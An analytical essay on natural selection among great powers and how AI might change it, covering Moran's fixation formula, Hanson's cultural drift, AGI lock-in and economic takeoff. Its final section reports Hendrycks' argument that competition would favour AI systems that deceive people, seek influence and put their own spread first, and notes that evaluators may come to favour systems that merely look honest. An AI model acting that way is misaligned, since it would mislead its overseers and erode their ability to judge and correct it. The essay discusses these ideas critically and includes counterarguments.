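In 1958 the Australian statistician Patrick Moran devised a simple model of selection and chance in a small population. Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, set it out as follows. There are N members, and one of them has a new trait. At each step one member produces a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a member picked at random, so the population never grows or shrinks. A member with the trait is r times as likely to be the one that reproduces as a member without it. Eventually either every member has the trait or none does. The chance that every member ends up with it is

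(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

or simply 1/N if the trait makes no difference and r is 1.

The formula comes from tracking j, the number of members that have the trait. At every stage, j is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so the average value of 1/rʲ stays the same from one step to the next. The quantity 1/rʲ starts at 1/r, because one member has the trait at first. It ends at 1 if the trait dies out and at 1/rᴺ if the trait takes over. If the chance of a takeover is ρ, then 1/r = (1 − ρ) + ρ/rᴺ, and solving for ρ gives the formula.

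The size of the population makes an enormous difference:

| Effect of the trait | Chance of taking over from one of 200 | Chance of taking over from one of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 0.5% | 20% |
| 10% advantage (r = 1.1) | 9.1% | 24% |
| Twofold advantage (r = 2) | 50% | 52% |
| 10% disadvantage (r = 0.9) | about 1 in 13 billion | 16% |

In a population of 200, a 10% advantage makes a trait 18 times as likely to spread from one member to all the others. In a population of five, it raises the chance only from 20% to 24%. So if all five great powers came to share an institution that one of them started with, that would be almost no evidence that the institution had helped. A harmful trait would almost never take over a population of 200, but would take over a population of five about one time in six. Even a trait that doubled its owner's chances of leaving a copy would disappear from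 a population of five nearly half the time.

A takeover by chance would also take a long time. With five members and a trait that makes no difference, it requires an average of 20 replacements. Great powers have lost their rank about once every 30 years, so 20 replacements would take roughly 600 years, three times as long as the period in the table.

Great powers violate nearly all of the model's assumptions. The model assumes a constant population, but the number of great powers fell from eight in 1898 to four in 1945. Newcomers bring their own traits, whereas the model allows only copies of existing members, and a steady supply of newcomers stops any trait from becoming permanent. Losses come in clusters rather than one at a time. Advantages also change, because other states tend to form alliances against whichever one is getting ahead.

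The most serious mismatch is that members in the model never change, while governments copy each other all the time. Other great powers set up general staffs after Prussia's helped it to defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, although both losers were still on the list. Such copying can make a useful institution universal within a few decades. Geography is a less serious problem. The model assumes that any member can replace any other, but Keller and Uğurlu prove that the formula also holds when members can replace only their neighbours, provided that the odds of being chosen to reproduce reflect each member's position in the network. The table therefore shows how little we could learn from the great powers' successes even if replacement were the only process at work, and it does not forecast their future.

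### Hanson's claim that culture is adrift

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has a similar worry about the number of cultures. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, he argues that selection among cultures used to keep humanity's customs adapted to their circumstances but has now broken down. He pictures each culture as a point on a map with one region where cultures thrive. The cloud of points can follow that region as it moves only if there are many points, they wander little by themselves, the region moves slowly, and cultures outside it die or shrink quickly.

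According to Hanson, all four conditions held in 1700, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of perhaps a thousand people each. Famine, disease and war soon ruined villages with harmful customs, and their neighbours absorbed what was left. People tried to live as their parents had, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double. Governments then turned peasants, often by force, into citizens of one or two hundred nations, and in the last century the elites of those nations came to think and act alike. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists for changing customs, and cultures hardly ever die.

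Hanson limits the claim to customs that people can't vary on their own. Technology and business methods still improve fast, because a firm can try something new without anyone else's agreement. By contrast, selling a kidney is legal only in Iran, so if allowing it is a good idea, other countries have only one example to learn from.

Hanson uses "drift" differently from geneticists. They mean chance differences in which members leave successors, whereas he means changes within cultures that selection does not guide, including changes that activists campaign for. In the Price equation, such changes belong in the transmission term. The Moran model therefore can't support his argument, although both suggest that harmful traits are more likely to prevail when there are few competitors.

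The New Guinean evidence gives Hanson some support. If a useful custom takes 500 to 1,000 years to spread by selection among groups, today's economy would double at least 25 times before one had spread. Hanson also points out that more of the life on Earth today came from fragmented habitats, such as rivers and coral reefs, than from large open ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than concentrated ones. He infers that selection between groups matters more than improvement within them. The industry comparison is weak evidence, though, because small firms may be common where new ideas are cheap to try.

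His main sign that culture has gone wrong is the fall in birth rates, which he traces to about half a dozen cultural trends. But he notes that these trends all push in the same direction. Random drift would not normally do that in so many countries at once. It seems more likely that the trends have a shared cause, such as longer schooling or better contraception, or that countries are copying one another.

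Hanson expects the world's population to shrink, innovation to stop, and fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish to come to dominate the world over a few centuries. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that this would be selection working as it should, because a better adapted culture would replace a poorly adapted one. Hanson replied that people who value their culture have reason to save it, as Romans who loved theirs had reason to resist Christian culture replacing it. That is a good reason for concern, but it concedes that selection still works. The process has become slow, and many people would dislike the result.

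The prediction about innovation is the weakest part. Ivan's essay on the interview, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, notes that the prediction relies on economic models in which new ideas depend on the number of people. It also notes that Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, says his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and laboratories have made discovery much less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing inventors but doubts that it will arrive in the next 50 to 100 years. Recent progress in AI makes that doubt hard to share. The essay adds that AI would not fix the underlying drift and might make it worse.

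## A few great powers equipped with AI

AI could strengthen or weaken selection among the great powers, depending on how it affects variation, inheritance and survival. This case is hypothetical because no state has yet handed most of its work to AI, but we know the starting conditions.

The United States and China lead in AI. Volz and Metz (2026) report in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the best American models about six months ahead. America's clearest advantage is in computer chips. The gap between the countries' models narrowed for much of 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in performance in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at about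 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a developer whose model scores only 3% lower than a rival's can still need six months of work to catch up.

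None of the other five current great powers has models that rival the leaders'. In AI, the population of great powers is therefore close to two, the number Waltz counted during the Cold War. If one of two states replaced the other, selection would supply at most one bit of information.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Officials can ask AI what to do, so two governments that take advice from similar models will tend to notice and overlook the same dangers. By contrast, two armies can use much the same rifle without their governments becoming alike.

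Suppose that each of two states has a 10% chance of making a disastrous mistake in the next century. If the mistakes are independent, there is an 18% chance that exactly one state makes one. If both states rely on the same AI model and always err together, there is a 10% chance that both make one and no chance that only one does. Each state's risk is still 10%, but the mistakes no longer create a difference between the states for selection to act on.

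Models are likely to stay fairly similar as long as developers can learn from each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and even this graph made similar systems much easier to build.

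Some differences between American and Chinese AI development persist. Bloomberg Intelligence says that American developers use plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese developers look for cheaper methods and may give up some performance. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Having dozens of developers gives China more variants to choose from, but this variation among firms becomes variation among states only if it changes how China is governed.

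### Inheritance that could become almost exact

States have so far struggled to keep their traits, since revolutions, new constitutions and new generations of officials all change them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that states could keep their traits better with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. Books get lost, and writing a value down always loses some of its meaning, but AGI systems could store very complicated values with digital error correction. They also need not age or die, unlike human leaders, whose successors often disagree with them. If an AGI's goals drifted, its operators might be able to restore an earlier copy.

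*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how a government might do this. The government would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, give that AGI the power to do so, and store copies of the AGI in several places. The AGIs that do the daily work might change as they kept learning, so the government could periodically reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution.

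AI would remove one of Yudkowsky's objections to evolution among firms, that a company cannot copy its chief executive into a spin-off. A state run largely by AI could copy its senior officials exactly. A region that seceded could start with a copy of the parent state's whole administration, and a conqueror could install a copy of its own in the country it conquered. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell once Soviet troops stopped supporting them, but an AI administration that shared the conqueror's aims might not need troops to keep it in power.

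Exact inheritance would also give small advantages time to compound. Suppose two powers have equal economies, and one has an institution that makes it grow 1% a year faster. After about 220 years, its economy will be nine times the size of the other's. Few institutions have lasted that long among the great powers, but an AGI could enforce one for the full 220 years.

But selection also needs new variants. Human DNA is copied very accurately, yet every child still has several dozen new mutations, and later adaptations begin with mutations like these. Between two states with permanently fixed constitutions, selection could happen only once. After one state displaced the other, evolution would stop, and the survivor would keep both its strengths and its faults.

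A state might fix its aims but let its AI change its methods. The AI could try new ways of taxing or fighting and keep the ones that served those aims, so the state's methods could become very sophisticated. This would be design rather than natural selection, and it would work equally well if there were no other states.

Fixed aims could still endanger a state. If its constitution permanently banned autonomous weapons and a rival gained a decisive advantage from them, the state could not copy the rival, as most threatened states have done. Lock-in would therefore make states more likely to be replaced in cases where governments used to adapt, so it could strengthen selection for a while before ending it.

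All of this is far from how developers treat AI today. They replace their leading models every few months, and each new model behaves somewhat differently from the last.

### Whether one power could outgrow the rest

Survival has been too equal among modern great powers for selection to do much. Forethought's essay on growth considers how AI could change that without a war. It argues that AGI would let a country turn output into more labour, by building more computers and robots, and that this labour would produce still more output. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives

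Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts out twice as large as another stays twice as large. Under this formula the gap widens. The larger economy's output would become infinite at a certain date, which is impossible, so the formula must fail before then. Halfway to that date, though, the larger economy is already three times the size of the smaller one, and when 90% of the time has passed it is eleven times the size.

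One of the essay's objections to its own argument is that countries trade, so the units that matter are trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded together, their bloc would be larger and would pull ahead. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks reaching that share is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70%.

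Britain's later history supports the argument less well. According to Assadi, Britain's share rose from about 1% to about 15%, but it didn't replace the other great powers. They learned to build railways and steelworks, and the American economy overtook Britain's before 1900.

Forethought regards copying of this kind as the most serious objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An AI system might, for example, teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in existing factories, so Germany would have the robots too. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that enrich the United States. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its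 allies that extends today's controls on chip exports.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would dwindle once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and a human spy couldn't join a company of AI systems. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could pull away if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about espionage is fair, but most of the copying in the German example comes from ordinary sales.

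A six-month lead matters more the faster economies grow. Forethought says output has doubled roughly every thirty years in recent history, and at that rate a country six months ahead of its rival has an economy about 1% larger. If output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be 41% larger, and if it doubled every month, 64 times as large.

A state whose share of world output falls from 20% to 1% remains in the population, and may be richer than before. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. He also notes that if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the others without being any richer. A lead in AI would therefore produce strong selection among states only if it also overcame nuclear deterrence,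 or if the leading state chose to absorb its rivals by other means.

Space could matter more than either, because it could give states the room and energy to reproduce. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Assadi imagines many groups spreading outwards, with those that use all their resources to copy themselves gradually claiming more space than those that want it for anything else. New settlements would then descend from particular parents and could inherit their aims exactly. If copying errors or experiments made some settlements different, a population of two could grow to thousands and go through many rounds of selection, which can't happen when great powers compete only on Earth.

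### Adopting a practice and being replaced

Many people expect competition to decide how states use AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from a history of how Europe's economy pulled ahead of China's, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. But selection is only one of the two ways competition can change states.

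The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology opens doors and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns, though Japan kept more firearms than his account suggests. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and Perry promised to return with more. Within fifteen years a revolution brought in a government determined to learn what had made the West strong.

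Dafoe's example shows how powerful this pressure can be, but no other state replaced Japan. The same state changed its policies and kept its emperor, its language and most of its people's way of life. This was horizontal copying. It would also be horizontal copying if one state let AI command its air defences and others did the same for fear of falling behind.

Dafoe could answer that the fear was justified, because a Japan that refused to modernise might well have become a colony. That is probably right, and it explains why Japan had only a limited time to choose. But a state that adopts one practice from a rival still keeps its other institutions, which would usually all disappear if the rival replaced it. Fear also depends on what a government believes. If American and Chinese generals both think that AI commanders win wars, both countries will have them, even if the belief is false. Replacement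 would eventually eliminate the mistake, but only if one side avoided it.

AI could make adoption even more common relative to replacement. Dafoe describes what one historian of aviation called vicarious selection. Engineers can test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building a hundred aircraft and seeing which ones crash. An AI system could similarly run thousands of simulated wars between states with different armies and policies. The losers would exist only in the simulation, and the government would decide which of the winners' methods to adopt.

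Assadi calls the outcome people fear an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, take up farming or die out. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says some people think ancient DNA supports the view that growing populations of farmers displaced the foragers.

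Farming spread through selection among societies where farmers replaced foragers, and through copying where foragers took it up to avoid defeat. Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future covers both selection and copying, so a world of AI-run states that nobody wanted would count as one even if every present-day state still existed.

Assadi accepts that choice and imitation explain more of the modern world than selection does. One reason is that technology now changes so quickly that an institution suited to one level of technology has no time to spread by selection before the next level makes something else useful. If AI speeds up invention, this should weaken selection among states further. Assadi expects selection pressure to return if technology eventually approaches its physical limits and stops changing, because the same practices would then stay advantageous indefinitely.

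Competition might also change how states treat their own people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would need them much less. With fewer voters having to fight, they could lose a reason to oppose wars, which would weaken the restraint that Rendall expects from democracies.

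States could come to stop depending on their citizens through selection, if states that kept citizens in charge made slower decisions and lost ground to states that did not. It seems more likely that states would do this out of fear of losing ground, or because their officials find it convenient. In that case, a state could stop depending on its citizens even if no rival had gained from doing so.

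### What choice would require

Assadi identifies three safeguards that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a strong advantage of defence over attack. A world government would end selection among states by leaving only one. Coordination would keep several states but forbid them certain advantages. A strong defensive advantage would let states ignore their competitors, so it is the only safeguard that could preserve a wide variety of them. Assadi compares this advantage to the ocean that protected some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands from farmers until ships could reach the islands.

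If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the safeguards, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each later probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. For example, chances of 90%, 80% and 70% give a minimum of about 50%. Assadi does not defend any particular figures. His point is that anyone who thinks an evolutionary future very unlikely must be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. (He lowers the result to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first.)

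The argument depends on that initial assumption. There is no world government today and little binding coordination, yet Assadi himself says that selection among states is weak. It could stay weak for a long time for other reasons, such as continual invention or governments' reluctance to conquer. His formula is therefore more convincing for the very distant future than for the next century.

Coordination is the safeguard most relevant to two rivals, and it sometimes works without a common government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved to the next spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Governments also agreed to stop using the gases that destroy the ozone layer.

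Agreements between armed rivals are harder because each side hides its strength and neither can be sure the other will keep its promises. AI might help with both problems. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that could reveal only the facts a negotiation needs, and "treaty bots", which two governments would build together to enforce an agreement. But joint engineering is risky. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that cheated in ways experts wouldn't notice. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

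When Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington in September 2026, Volz and Metz reported that expectations of a serious agreement on AI were low because both governments thought the AI race would be decisive and neither trusted the other. Two parties should find it easier to agree than twenty, but with only two, a single refusal is enough to end the effort.

A government can also choose to learn from other states, but this is difficult. It has to notice that another state is doing well, work out which practice is responsible, understand that practice well enough to reproduce it, persuade its own officials to change, and finish before circumstances change again. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that armies often fail to learn this way, because the causes of victory are hard to identify and large organisations are hard to reform.

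AI would help states most with noticing and understanding what other countries do, since it can read their laws and budgets in full and draft versions that fit local law. It would help less with working out what made those countries successful. There have been very few wars between great powers, and none between powers that both relied on AI, so even a perfect analyst would have little evidence. Officials who stand to lose from a reform would still resist it, unless AI had already replaced them. And if AI makes the world change faster, governments will have less time to finish their reforms.

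Better learning would improve reforms but weaken selection. States that can quickly identify and copy what works will seldom die because they lack it, and they will differ less from one another.

### Luck in a population of two

With only two competitors, winning is very weak evidence of merit. By Moran's formula, a trait with a 10% advantage would displace its only rival about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a trait with no advantage.

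Luck could also decide which state leads in AI when lock-in becomes possible. Few people had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped about a trillion dollars off American technology stocks, according to a caption in Gul's article. If the United States is six months ahead at the time of lock-in, the world may get an American constitution, but a few chip shortages or breakthroughs could produce a Chinese one instead. In either case, features of the leading state that had nothing to do with its success in AI would spread too, much as upper houses of parliament spread because rich states had them.

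Dafoe thinks that the character and ideas of individual leaders can decide a great deal at turning points in history. A president could lock in a policy that would normally have lasted only until the next election. Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". The United States replaced its constitution within two years and has amended the new one 27 times, but an AGI ordered to enforce the first one might have preserved it for as long as Adams predicted.

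The eventual winner may not be a great power yet. Assadi writes that someone in the year 600 who asked which state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

### Selection on the AI systems inside each state

Selection might have much more effect on AI systems than on the states that use them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because the systems vary, developers base new versions on old ones, and companies and armies use some far more than others. He expected competition to favour systems that gain influence, deceive people and put their own spread first, because organisations that insisted on safer but slower systems would lose to those that did not.

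AI systems could evolve faster than states. If 1% of the AI agents in a government are of some new type, and this type does 10% better than the rest each time the government replaces its agents, it will make up 99% of the agents after about 96 rounds. With one round a month, that takes eight years. With one round every 177 years, the average time a great power has kept its rank, it would take about 17,000 years. Developers can also copy AI systems exactly and introduce as much new variation as they like, so these populations come much closer to the conditions for paradigm selection than any population of states.

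Assadi describes where this might lead if digital minds did most of the world's work. They might become more devoted to their jobs, or more afraid of doing them badly. In an extreme case that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness turned out to have no economic use.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that selection does not always produce selfishness. Wolves evolved without anyone guiding them, but people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, the process is more like breeding dogs, and people can favour systems that are honest and helpful.

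The comparison with dogs is reasonable, but a breeder can usually see whether a dog is friendly. Officials will often have to judge an AI system by its reports and test results, and so may favour systems that are good at looking honest. The comparison also weakens if AI systems begin to choose their own successors, which Boudry and Friederich's argument does not rule out.

Selection inside a state can work against the state. An AI system that writes persuasive budget requests might spread through every ministry because each one that uses it gets more money, although the country gains nothing and pays for the waste. States replace one another too slowly to correct this. The government would have to notice the problem and ban the system, or compare its AI systems with trusted originals and restore any that had changed. This lock-in would protect the state from evolution among its own parts,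 if the originals were worth keeping.
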